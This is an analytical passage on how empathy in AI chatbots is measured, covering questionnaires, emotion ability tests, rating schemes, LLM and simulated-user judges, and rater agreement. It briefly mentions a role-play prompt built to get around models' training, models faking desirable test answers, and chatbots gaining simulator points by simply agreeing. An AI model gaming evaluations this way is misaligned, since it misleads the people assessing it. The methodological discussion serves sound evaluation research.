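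To find out what the component reflects, Plisiecki and colleagues also asked the models to answer as a typical human would. The variance between models typically fell by about 61%. For an item about almost feeling the pain of an unhappy acquaintance, the variance was 13 times as large without that instruction as with it. Evidently, the models give similar accounts of what people say about empathy but differ in whether they say it of themselves. Three psychology students, who did not know the hypothesis, then rated the content of 300 items. Models at one end of the component agreed more with items about inner life and less with socially desirable ones.

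This explanation is incomplete, since the rated properties accounted for only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were tied to the component. Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that developers train models to be agreeable and to avoid presenting themselves as human, but they did not test this. A uniform company policy is unlikely to be the cause, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro differed widely.

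Refusals also depend on the wording. About 7% of the answers in the condition without special instructions were missing or unusable, and nine of the 50 models failed to complete Davis's 28 items. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) introduced a role-playing prompt intended to get around models' training and obtain more usable answers. This addresses missing data but makes it less clear whether the answers describe the model or the role.

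A low questionnaire score is therefore poor evidence of low empathy. Chatbots may not share anyone's feelings, but a developer could raise a model's score above the students' average by training it to answer "always" to the empathic items and "never" to the callous ones, without changing how it treats users.

### Do the questionnaires keep their structure?

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that psychologists routinely check measurement invariance when they use a test on a new group of people. Researchers need to make the same check when they give a human test to a language model.

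The evidence on empathy questionnaires conflicts. In *Can Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive and Affective Empathy as Humans?*, GPT-4 reproduced the human dimensions of two questionnaires, including Davis's, but scored lower than humans. Llama 3 did not reproduce those dimensions. Plisiecki and colleagues found two factors in Davis's questionnaire, whereas Davis had found four.

The disagreement may come from what each study counted as a respondent. Factor analysis needs many respondents who differ from one another. Plisiecki and colleagues treated each model as one respondent, which left them 41 complete sets of answers for 28 items. The GPT-4 study discusses how to make one model simulate a varied group of participants, but the factors found in such a sample may describe the people being imitated. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) tested 17 models on sexism,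 racism and morality without using factor analysis, on the ground that models do not meet its assumptions. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared three models with people on two personality questionnaires and concluded that the questionnaires do not measure similar constructs in models and people, and that the constructs may not exist in models at all.

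Unstable answers are a smaller problem. When Plisiecki and colleagues repeated three items with identical prompts, the models gave the same answer 70.5% of the time. Averages over 35 repeated items were much steadier, with a correlation of 0.915.

Stable answers can still be uninformative. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times and almost never refused. The answers formed five highly reliable factors, but these barely predicted how 151 people rated the models' replies, with an average correlation of 0.09. Models that described themselves as more cautious were not rated as more cautious (−0.14), even though human raters and LLM judges largely agreed on which models were cautious (0.63). None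 of the five factors is empathy, and correlations across only 25 models are imprecise. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that empathy questionnaires fail only because their items were written for people.

Contreras also asked about the same tendencies through direct statements and through short scenarios, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders. This may help explain why *Assessing Empathy Capability in Large Language Models*, which used a scenario-based scale, reports higher empathy in language models than in humans.

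Test format also complicates the popular summary that models have stronger cognitive than affective empathy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, presents this view as tentative and warns that researchers have only superficially adapted the human instruments. It cites results from Williams and Rosman, who measured cognitive empathy with tests that had an answer key and affective empathy with a questionnaire. Their design therefore cannot show whether the gap they found is between two kinds of empathy or two kinds of test.

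### Emotion tests with an answer key

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) report the best-known result on ability tests in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*. In December 2024 and January 2025, they gave five published tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies.

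| Test | Task | Basis of the answer key | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | Choose the most effective action for someone in a difficult situation | Expert judgement | 78% | 52% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Understanding | Choose what someone most likely feels, or what caused it | Appraisal theory, which derives emotions from how people evaluate events | 78% | 60% |
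| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (Blends) | Name the two emotions in a longer story | Theory and data on the signs of each emotion | 85% | 67% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | Choose two thoughts you would have in a stressful work situation | Adaptive and maladaptive coping strategies | 86% | 56% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | Choose what you would do about another person's emotion at work | Conflict-management theory | 75% | 45% |

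The size of the models' lead depends on which people they are compared with. On the test of emotion understanding, Williams and Rosman compared them with psychology students in Sydney, who averaged 71%. GPT-4o scored 80%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 71%, so the lead was nine points at most. On their test about lies and misunderstandings, three models had perfect scores, and the highest-scoring human group was British eight-year-olds.

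The two workplace tests, which show the widest gaps, also ask people what they would think or do. Someone who admits to brooding over criticism loses points, while a model has no such habit to report and can choose the best option. On the regulation test, random choices would earn 50% on average, so the human average of 56% is barely above guessing. Many people probably reported what they actually do, since it is hard to believe that adults know so little about coping with stress.

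Language model researchers also built their own emotion tests. EQ-Bench, which Samuel Paech introduced in 2023, originally had models read a dialogue and estimate how intensely a character would feel several emotions. Models' scores correlated closely with their scores on a test of general knowledge. In 2024, Sabour and colleagues introduced EmoBench, a set of 400 handwritten questions in English and Chinese about what characters feel, why they feel it and what would help. The models of the time scored well below the average person, but Schlegel and colleagues found the reverse a year later. Newer models explain part of the reversal, but the difficulty of the questions also matters, so any claim that models do better than people applies only to the test used.

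In 2026 these results are mostly of historical interest. Much stronger models have replaced the six that averaged 81%, and current systems probably score too close to the maximum for the five tests to distinguish between them well. EQ-Bench now uses an LLM judge to grade role-played conversations.

### Could the models have seen the answers?

The item lists for three of the five tests are online, two of them as supplements to a 2008 article, and may well be in the training data. Schlegel and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that memorised items explain the scores, because the models did best on the workplace regulation test, whose items are protected by copyright. Copyright does not guarantee that those items stayed out of the training data.

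Schlegel and colleagues also asked ChatGPT-4 to write new versions of the tests, and readers judged 88% of the new scenarios not to be close copies of any original. People's scores on the old and new versions correlated at 0.46. The new versions varied in quality, with people averaging 93% on one and 47% on another, but a system that had only memorised answers could not have written them. A cleaner check for memorisation would use unpublished items, with questions and answer keys that people wrote after the model's training ended.

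Familiarity with the theory behind a scoring key is harder to rule out. Textbooks list the coping strategies that the regulation test counts as adaptive, and a model trained on textbooks can recognise them in the options. That is legitimate in a test of knowledge about emotions, and Schlegel and colleagues claim little more when they call the models' responses consistent with accurate knowledge. The familiarity becomes a problem when someone treats the score as evidence that a system can understand a particular person's emotions.

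The tests score the typical answer as correct. In one item on the emotion understanding test, an unpleasant supervisor leaves, and the correct answer is that the employee feels relief. An employee who had just made peace with the supervisor might feel regret, but the employee is hypothetical, so the answer can't be checked against a real person's feelings. A perfect score would therefore show agreement with a theory of what most people feel, developed mainly in Western countries, rather than empathic accuracy.

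The answer options can also reveal which answer is expected. In one item, a man starts a job where nobody is friendly, and the choices include leaving the job and making an effort to be friendly himself. A test-taker could guess the expected answer without understanding the man's situation. Models are good at this sort of guessing. *The use of GPT-4o and Other Large Language Models* (2024) summarises work by Phillips and Robie, who found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than business students at faking desirable answers to a personality test for a job.

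Such cues cannot fully explain the scores. In the workplace management test, each of five strategies, including avoidance and competition, is correct for four of the 20 items. A model that always chose the kindest strategy would score about 20%, but the weakest of the six models scored 67%. Models have also done well without answer options to choose from. In *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard each scored 97 on a test that asks for written descriptions of how people in a scenario would feel, compared with averages of 56 for French men and 59 for French women. Scores on that test depend more on using specific and varied emotion words than on accuracy, which favours a fluent writer.

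The results support the claim that 2024 models had learned a great deal about how emotions usually work, at least in text. The evidence is weaker for faces. When Williams and Rosman showed models photographs of eyes, GPT-4o averaged 83%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged only 40%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised happiness 6% of the time.

### From the right answer to the right reply

A test item provides much of what a listener in a conversation would have to work out. One workplace item describes a colleague who has lost his job, states that he is sad and desperate, and lists five possible responses. The same colleague might tell a chatbot only that he won't be in on Monday and someone else is taking over his projects. The chatbot would have to notice that something is wrong, judge whether he wants comfort or practical help, and write the reply. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that their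 tests have clear, predefined structures, whereas real exchanges are often ambiguous and incomplete.

In an early study by Schaaff and colleagues, ChatGPT was asked to rewrite neutral sentences to express a given emotion. It succeeded in 55 of 60 cases, including every case of anger. But when the researchers sent it the opening lines of some 20,000 emotional conversations, their software classified 58% of its replies to angry messages as joyful and only 18% as angry. The software was right only 78% of the time on a small set of labelled sentences, and an angry user may not want an angry reply. The results still suggest that a model's ability to produce an emotion on request does not predict which emotion it will show in conversation.

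*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) examines whether a model internally represents the user's emotional state, attends to the emotionally relevant parts of the message and carries that information into its reply. A simpler behavioural test would give the same model each situation twice, once as a multiple-choice item and once as a message from the person concerned. If the model often chose the right response to the item but failed to give it in reply to the message, its test score would be a poor guide to how it behaves in conversation.

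## How the empathy of a reply is scored

When a chatbot writes its own reply instead of choosing from a list, there is no answer key, so a judge has to read the reply and give it a numerical score. Scoring methods differ in how much of the conversation the judge sees, who the judge is, what question the judge answers and how researchers combine the answers.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares four rating schemes using 50 conversations from each scheme's own dataset. In every conversation, one party describes a personal difficulty and the other tries to help.

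| Scheme | What the judge reads | Original raters | Questions and scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues (2018) | A text conversation, typically 5 turns | Two crowdworkers per conversation | Empathy, relevance and fluency, each from 1 to 5 |
| EPITOME (2020) | One post on a support forum and one response | One briefly trained freelancer per response | Three kinds of empathic communication, each 0 (none), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) |
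| Perceived Empathy (2024) | One account of a personal situation and one written response | Two to four crowdworkers per response | Nine questions, each from 1 to 7 |
| Lend an Ear pilot (2025) | A live text conversation, typically 13 turns | Two to eleven crowdworkers per conversation | Six behaviours, each from 1 to 5 |

### From one question to nine

For EmpatheticDialogues, 810 online workers took turns as speaker and listener. The speaker described a situation that matched one of 32 emotion labels, such as proud, sad or anxious, and the listener replied without seeing the label. Raters judged whether the responses showed an understanding of the speaker's feelings. Their ratings support a claim about perceived understanding, but not about concern for the speaker. Raters also had to decide for themselves whether a condolence, a paraphrase or a good question counts as understanding. The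 ratings don't measure empathic accuracy, because raters didn't compare the reply with the speaker's emotion label.

EPITOME scores empathy with three codes. Emotional reactions express warmth, compassion or concern. Interpretations communicate an understanding of the person's feelings and experiences, and explorations try to find out more about them. In one example from Reddit, the responder asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The original rater coded this as a strong exploration, but three communication experts coded it as weak, saying that it was superficial and pushed the effort back onto the person seeking help.

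EPITOME's codes describe the empathy a reply expresses. They can't show what the responder felt, and a coder who sees only the text can't check whether an interpretation is correct. The reply that wrongly told the bereaved woman she must feel lonely would still earn credit for interpretation.

Perceived Empathy scores responses by their effect rather than their wording. For this dataset, 501 people recorded accounts of complex personal situations. Another 233 people wrote responses to some of the accounts, and Microsoft's Bing Chat generated responses to the rest. The people who had shared their situations rated how heard the responses made them feel. In a follow-up study, 1,449 other people judged how far each response would make its recipient feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. They also rated the responder's emotional support, practical support and effort.

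The ratings from the people who shared their situations are direct evidence of perceived empathy. In the follow-up ratings, raters predict someone else's reaction, and they can be wrong even when they agree with one another. The effort question is a particularly poor fit for chatbots, since a language model can produce a long, careful-looking reply in seconds.

Lend an Ear is the only one of the four schemes that also counts harmful behaviour. As in the later experiment with 968 adults, its total is the score for three helpful behaviours (validating, encouraging and showing understanding) minus the score for three harmful ones (unsolicited advice, self-focus and dismissal). A polite reply that does none of the six scores 0, while a dismissive one scores below 0. EPITOME gives zeros to both an insult and a neutral remark.

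In one pilot conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts counted this as dismissing emotions because it treated the partner's trouble as something everyone has. Such ratings are evidence about conversational skill as defined by a particular theory of good support, under which unsolicited advice is a fault.

### The same two replies under three schemes

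Suppose the bereaved woman tells two chatbots about her first day back at work. One sends a warm but general reply: "I'm so sorry for your loss. Whatever you're feeling right now is completely valid. I care about you, and I'm here for you."

The other sends a plain but specific reply: "It's only been a week since your dad died, and you had to hide in the toilets to cry. Ask your manager for the rest of the week off. What was going through your mind at lunch?"

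The ratings below are invented, but each is a plausible answer to the scheme's questions.

| Scheme | Warm reply | Specific reply | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPITOME: reactions + interpretations + explorations | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | Specific |
| Perceived Empathy: average for understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for, seen | (4 + 6 + 5 + 6 + 6 + 3) ÷ 6 = 5.0 | (5 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 6) ÷ 6 = 4.3 | Warm |
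| Lend an Ear: helpful behaviours − harmful behaviours | (5 + 1 + 1) − (1 + 1 + 1) = 4 | (2 + 4 + 4) − (5 + 1 + 1) = 3 | Warm |

Under EPITOME, the warm reply gets full marks for emotional reactions but no marks for anything else, because it could have answered almost any sad message. It scores better on the six Perceived Empathy questions, since several of them concern acceptance and care. Under Lend an Ear, the result depends on the specific reply's one sentence of advice about the manager. Without that sentence, the reply's rating for unsolicited advice would fall from 5 to 1, and its total would rise from 3 to 7. Yet the same advice would earn credit on Perceived Empathy's question about practical support.

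Another rater might give different scores, and adding up EPITOME's codes is a choice that gives a question the same weight as a condolence. The one-point gap under Lend an Ear is also too small for readers to notice reliably. But the reversal doesn't depend on rating error, because the schemes reward different things. If two chatbots differ mainly in style, which one ranks as more empathic can depend on the scheme.

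### Rubrics for LLM judges

These four schemes began with human raters. Several papers from 2026 instead use an LLM judge with a written rubric. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), the judge scores every chatbot reply from 1 to 10 for empathy. Its instructions are to focus only on empathy, not tone, but the rubric describes the lowest band as "cold, dismissive, robotic" and requires some warmth for a 7. It is hard to see how a judge could assess warmth while ignoring tone.

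The same paper has a separate rubric for specificity and engagement, on which generic replies that overlook the user's main points score low. The warm reply above could therefore get a 7 for empathy and a 2 for specificity. Separating the two makes each score easier to interpret, but it also makes the empathy score more a measure of expressed warmth. A reader who sees only that score would not know that the reply ignored nearly everything the woman had said.

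*EmoLLM* (2026) uses a broader rubric, with a single score from 1 to 5 that covers acknowledging the user's emotional state, giving supportive and relevant guidance, and avoiding dismissive language. A middling score could therefore mean poor acknowledgement with good guidance or the reverse. Guidance raises this score, whereas unsolicited advice lowers a Lend an Ear score. Rubrics like these support claims about expressed empathy as each rubric defines it, if the judge applies that definition.

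### Choosing between two replies

One person's 4 may be another person's 3. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem by showing a judge two replies to the same message and asking which is better. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns many such choices into a ranking. It gives each system *i* a strength, θᵢ, and assumes that the probability of its reply beating system *j*'s is:

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) ÷ (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

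A computer finds the strengths that best fit the observed choices. Researchers often convert them to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, as in *HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares people's and models' replies in emotional-support dialogues:

rating = 1500 + 400 × (θᵢ − average θ) ÷ ln 10

On this scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. HEART rates GPT-5 at 1611.8 and the older GPT-4o at 1495.9, a gap of 115.9 points. The odds are therefore 10^(115.9 ÷ 400), or about 1.95 to 1, so GPT-5 should win about 66% of direct comparisons.

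That percentage is a prediction from the model, not a count of votes. The two can differ because HEART gives decisive wins more weight than narrow ones. Its leaderboard lists GPT-5 as winning 85.9% of its comparisons, although GPT-5's rating implies only about 66% against an average opponent. The raw counts show how often people preferred a system.

Ratings of this kind are also purely relative. Adding the same amount to every strength changes none of the probabilities, so the top system's replies could still be cold, just less cold than the others. One number per system also can't show whether readers disagree about what they want. The gap would be about 70 points if 60% of readers always chose the warm reply and 40% always chose the specific one, but it would be the same if every reader chose the warm reply 60% of the time.

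What a pairwise rating measures depends on the question raters are asked. HEART's human raters chose the message that best continued the conversation "in a natural and empathic way", so they could choose a reply because it sounded natural. Their ratings are evidence of readers' preferences, which depend only partly on perceived empathy.

### Ratings from the users themselves

All of these judges are outsiders, except the people who rated responses to their own accounts for Perceived Empathy. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) had recipients rate each turn of a conversation. They recruited employees of a large technology company and asked them to consult a chatbot whenever they wanted help, at least five times over about four weeks. Of the 151 people who submitted any conversations, 109 completed the study, and their 695 conversations form the dataset. About 44% of these conversations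 concerned information tasks such as writing or learning a skill, 30% personal issues and 26% issues at work.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four systems without telling them which one. The systems were GPT-4, GPT-4 with instructions to be empathic, Llama 2 70B, and GPT-3.5 with an added step that tracked the user's intent and noted details to remember. All four are now several generations old, so the study is more useful for understanding users' judgements than for ranking models.

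Suh and colleagues derived seven dimensions from earlier work on empathy in people and machines. They worded each one to describe what a user could observe, not what the system might feel.

| Dimension | What the chatbot should demonstrate | A case from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Affective understanding | Recognising the user's feelings | A user who found seven productivity tips overwhelming received three more |
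| Cognitive understanding | Recognising the user's perspective, goals and intentions | A user preparing for a backpacking trip had to give four rounds of feedback to get a detailed plan |
| Response appropriateness | Adapting the response, including when to give advice | A reply acknowledged a user's anxiety before offering advice, which the user found helpful |
| Prosocial expression | Showing concern and a desire to help | A user heartbroken about suing their own sister received a reply that the system was unable to help |
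| Interest | Showing curiosity and attention | The chatbot asked to see a list of priorities before summarising it, to the user's pleasant surprise |
| Contextual understanding | Taking the user's circumstances into account | A user who described sadness and possible depression received generic suggestions |
| Relational continuity | Recalling earlier details and using them | The chatbot remembered that a user had cut some dog walks short, and the user felt heard |

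After each conversation, users rated every reply for overall empathy and on the seven dimensions, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), or marked it "not applicable". They then rated the conversation as a whole. Users considered empathy applicable to only 45.9% of the 6,997 turns. In a rating scheme without a "not applicable" option, raters would have to score the other turns too.

For whole conversations, response appropriateness had the highest average rating (4.13) and relational continuity the lowest (3.83). The seven ratings rose and fell together so closely that Suh and colleagues averaged them into one score (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency between items with a maximum of 1, was 0.94). But of the turns that users rated on all seven dimensions, 8.4% were rated poor on one dimension and good on another.

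Conversations in which at least one reply was rated poorly on any dimension scored 0.66 points lower overall, after accounting for the user, the system and the task. GPT-4 with the empathy instructions scored between 0.35 and 0.47 points above the other three systems. How much empathy users had wanted beforehand did not predict their ratings. Ratings correlated positively (0.60 to 0.66) with users' reports that the task had succeeded, that the conversation was engaging and positive, and that they would use the chatbot again.

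Some of these relationships may be inflated, because the same person rated the individual replies, the whole conversation and its success in one sitting. The instructions for GPT-4 drew on the same seven dimensions as the rating form, which in effect coached it on what participants would rate. Participants also read the definitions before each conversation, and this changed the standard one of them applied. That participant had at first pictured empathy as phrases like "that sounds really hard", but after reading the definitions wanted a chatbot to ask, validate or advise at the right time.

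The users' comments show why outsiders can struggle to reproduce such ratings. One user typed "simple steps to adopt", meaning leadership skills, and received an answer about adopting a child. The same user marked replies down for not including videos but had never asked for any. GPT-4o read 672 of the conversations and estimated users' average ratings. It matched the rounded level 48.7% of the time, barely better than always guessing the most common level (47%).

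SENSE-7 therefore supports claims about empathy as perceived by the user, whose perception matters most. But each rating depends on the user's expectations as well as the reply, so a chatbot's average could change with a different group of users. The participants were technology workers who were mostly positive about AI, and fewer than a third of their conversations were about personal issues.

### Simulated users

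Some benchmarks have a language model play the user because real users are slow and costly to recruit. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives each simulated user a personality, a background story, a goal and an intention that it must not reveal. In the paper's 100 scenarios, some simulated users want someone to listen, while others want practical advice, praise or help with self-reflection.

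After each reply, the simulator writes down what the chatbot was trying to express, whether this fits the hidden intention and how the character feels about it. It then changes the character's emotion, a number from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points in either direction and writes the next message in a matching mood. The character says goodbye happily if the number reaches 100, and breaks off the conversation if it falls below 10. A chatbot's score is the average final emotion across all scenarios.

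Suppose a simulated version of the bereaved woman starts with a score of 50 and secretly wants someone to listen. An invitation to talk adds 8 points, a list of coping tips takes away 6 and a question about her father adds 7, so she ends at 59. If she secretly wanted practical advice instead, the tips might raise the score. This is an advantage over a fixed rubric, because the chatbot has to work out what a particular person wants. But in 11 of the scenarios, the character wants to hear that they are not at fault, so a chatbot can gain points just by agreeing.

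Zhang and colleagues offer two main pieces of evidence that the emotion score is meaningful. First, across ten models, the score correlated at 0.82 with ratings on a questionnaire about the quality of helping relationships. But DeepSeek-V3, the model that played the users, also filled in the questionnaire, using the thoughts and feelings it had written as the character. By Campbell and Fiske's standards, agreement between methods this similar is closer to reliability than to validity. The second piece of evidence is stronger. Four people judged whether the character's emotion should rise or fall at 100 points in the dialogues, and on average they agreed with the simulator 85% of the time. However, they were still imagining the character's reaction rather than reporting their own.

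The scores also depend on which model plays the user. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o in that role, the average score rose from 46.5 to 64.8, partly because GPT-4o rewarded superficial reassurance. The chatbots' ranking changed much less. A score of 60 therefore cannot be interpreted unless the report names the model that played the user.

*User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) still reports the average emotion score from this benchmark. EmoLLM has one model play the user and another rate the user's final emotional state from 1 to 5. It also divides the improvement by the number of turns. A chatbot that lifts the user from 2 to 4 scores 0.5 per turn if it takes four turns but only 0.25 if it takes eight, even though a grieving person might prefer the longer conversation.

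Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, track two qualities from 0 to 100: how upset the user is, and how willing the user is to trust and engage with the chatbot. Each of their 213 test scenarios has its own starting point, a realistic good outcome and a clear failure. For each quality, the score is:

- (final − start) ÷ (success − start), if the user moved towards success
- −(final − start) ÷ (failure − start), if the user moved towards failure

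Scores cannot go above 1 or below −1. For example, suppose a user's distress starts at 80 and ends at 50, where 30 counts as success and 95 as failure. The distress score is (50 − 80) ÷ (30 − 80) = 0.60. If trust starts at 45 and ends at 35, where 85 counts as success and 5 as failure, the trust score is −(35 − 45) ÷ (5 − 45) = −0.25. With equal weights, the combined score is 0.175, or +17.5 on the benchmark's leaderboard. The combined score does not show that the user feels better but trusts the chatbot less.

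In some scenarios, the chatbot has to comfort a person in distress. In others, it has to repair trust after its own mistake, build rapport with a stranger or hold a boundary while a user pressures it. With Qwen3-Max as the main simulator, nearly all of the 15 models tested scored above zero for comforting users, but all 15 scored below zero for holding boundaries, a weakness that a benchmark limited to comfort would not have measured.

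Each of the two simulators that Zhu and colleagues used ranked its own model higher than the other simulator did. Qwen3-Max ranked third when it simulated the users and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second with itself as the simulator and tenth with Qwen3-Max. The researchers also collected more than 4,000 judgements from people who talked to pairs of unnamed models and chose the one that handled the scenario better. With each simulator's own model left out, the human ranking correlated at 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's ranking and at 0.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Agreement with human judgements is better evidence than agreement between simulators, although handling a scenario well is a broader quality than empathy.

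A simulated-user score is thus evidence of how well a chatbot's replies suit a described person, as another language model simulates that person. The score can also be used as a training target. Zhu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on feedback from Qwen3-Max, and the small model's score rose from −22.4 to +22.4. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the users instead, it rose from −23.7 to +16.6, so most of the improvement was not specific to one simulator. The trained model also did better on two other benchmarks, but those too used language models as users or judges, so the results don't show whether a person in distress would notice the difference.

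## How far raters agree and scores repeat

If two judges give the same reply very different scores, the scores depend more on the judges than on the reply. Scores should also repeat across similar conversations. If a chatbot averages 4.2 on one set and 3.6 on a similar set, neither average predicts well how it will reply next.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters each code 100 replies for explorations on EPITOME's scale from 0 (none) to 2 (strong). The counts are invented.

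| | Rater B gives 0 | Rater B gives 1 | Rater B gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A gives 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Rater A gives 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Rater A gives 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

The raters gave the same code to 60 of the 100 replies, but some matches would occur by chance. Each rater coded 40% of the replies as 0, so if their ratings were unrelated, both would still code about 16 replies as 0. The same calculation gives 16 chance matches for code 1 and 4 for code 2, or 36 in all. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved, here (60 − 36) ÷ (100 − 36) = 0.375.

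Plain kappa treats a 0 against a 1 as just as bad as a 0 against a 2. Weighted kappa takes the size of the disagreement into account, usually by squaring it:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed squared differences ÷ squared differences expected by chance)

In the table, 40 replies differ by one point and none by two, so the observed total is 40. If the ratings were unrelated, 48 replies would differ by one point and 16 by two, for a total of 48 × 1 + 16 × 4 = 112. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 40 ÷ 112 = 0.64. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

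Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, one minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement, but it can be used with any number of raters and when some ratings are missing. It estimates chance agreement from all the raters' ratings pooled together, so it gives a slightly lower value for the same ratings when one rater is consistently more generous. The two raters in the example used each code equally often, so their alpha is also 0.64.

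Chance-corrected measures of agreement, such as kappa, can be low even when raters nearly always match. If two raters each call 5 of 100 replies dismissive but agree on only 2 of those, they match on 94 replies. Their kappa is 0.37, because raters who labelled replies at random at the same rate would match on about 90. Percent agreement therefore can't be compared directly with kappa.

### Experts, crowdworkers and a model judge

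The most detailed evidence on empathy comes from Kumar and colleagues' 2025 comparison of four rating schemes. Three communication experts, all co-authors of the paper, answered the schemes' 21 questions for each of 50 conversations, for a total of 1,050 ratings per expert. The researchers compared these with 2,844 ratings by crowdworkers and 3,150 by three language models from 2024 and 2025. Most of the results for models come from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

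The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers. (The last figure is the median of the results for the 21 questions, though one passage of the paper gives it as 0.20.) Agreement varied widely from question to question.

| Question | Expert with expert | Experts with Gemini | Experts with crowdworkers |
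|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Shifting focus to oneself (Lend an Ear) | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Empathy (EmpatheticDialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
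| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

The figure of 0.60 doesn't show that Gemini is a better judge than an expert. Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the median of the three experts, which reduces the effect of any one expert's quirks, but compared each expert with another individual. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, warns against the same misreading of its own results. Gemini also had more help than the crowdworkers. Its prompt included a long guide to empathic listening and three examples with the experts' scores, whereas EPITOME's original raters had up to an hour of training and those for Lend an Ear saw an example for each behaviour. Some of Gemini's agreement therefore reflects its ability to follow these particular experts' standards.

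People wrote all 200 supportive contributions. The study is good evidence that a language model can grade human support, which can be blunt or include clumsy advice. But chatbots' replies are more uniform and polished, which could make them harder to tell apart.

Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. They found strong interpretations in 50% of the EPITOME responses, compared with 20% for the experts. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding, a disagreement that never occurred between two experts. Four crowdworkers each read the line "Yea, we all wish things were different" differently, as validating, encouraging, understanding or dismissive. Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay raters give credit for good intentions, but the crowdworkers may also have put in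 less effort.

Matthew Groh, a co-author, suggests in Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* that the models succeeded because they were trained on so many attempts at comfort that they learned the common ways of expressing empathy. That familiarity could be a weakness when a model judges empathy, since a reply can use all the right expressions and still miss the point.

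### Visible acts and inferred understanding

Experts agree most about features that are explicit in the text. A question usually has a question mark, advice recommends something, and a supporter who changes the subject to their own life starts writing "I". Experts agree less about interpretations. To rate one, a judge has to infer what the person in trouble feels, decide whether the responder understood it, and decide how much understanding counts as strong, and raters make different assumptions about what the transcript leaves out.

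The 0.29 for interpretations understates how well two of the experts agreed with each other, at 0.62. The other two pairs, at 0.26 and 0.29, both include the third expert, who evidently applied a different standard. This also explains how Gemini could reach 0.59 with the experts' median, which the two experts who agreed largely determine. A shared codebook might have removed the difference. Kumar and colleagues gave their experts only a brief overview and regard the results as a lower limit on what experts can achieve. They cite work on another scheme for comforting messages in which trained coders reached an alpha of 0.73.

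The kind of empathy that is hardest to rate consistently differs between studies. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) compared a model's ratings of therapy transcripts with those of trained lay annotators, using 50 utterances for each kind of empathy. Agreement was highest for interpretation (0.749 on the intraclass correlation, an agreement measure with a maximum of 1) and lowest for emotional reactions (0.601), the reverse of the experts' pattern on EPITOME. In *What Users Cannot See*, two experts agreed at 0.80 on how far a reply soothes and at 0.69 on how far it reframes the problem, but at only 0.40 on how far it endorses. The last figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Definitions, training and the type of conversation all seem to affect agreement as much as visibility does.

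In Kumar and colleagues' data, the model judges' one serious weakness was in recognising replies that dismiss emotions. Gemini's agreement with the experts here had a kappa of only 0.17, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better. Kappa tends to be low for rare behaviours, but the experts reached 0.49 with each other on the same conversations. A developer who used one of these judges to find such replies would have missed many or raised many false alarms.

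### Choosing between chatbots' replies

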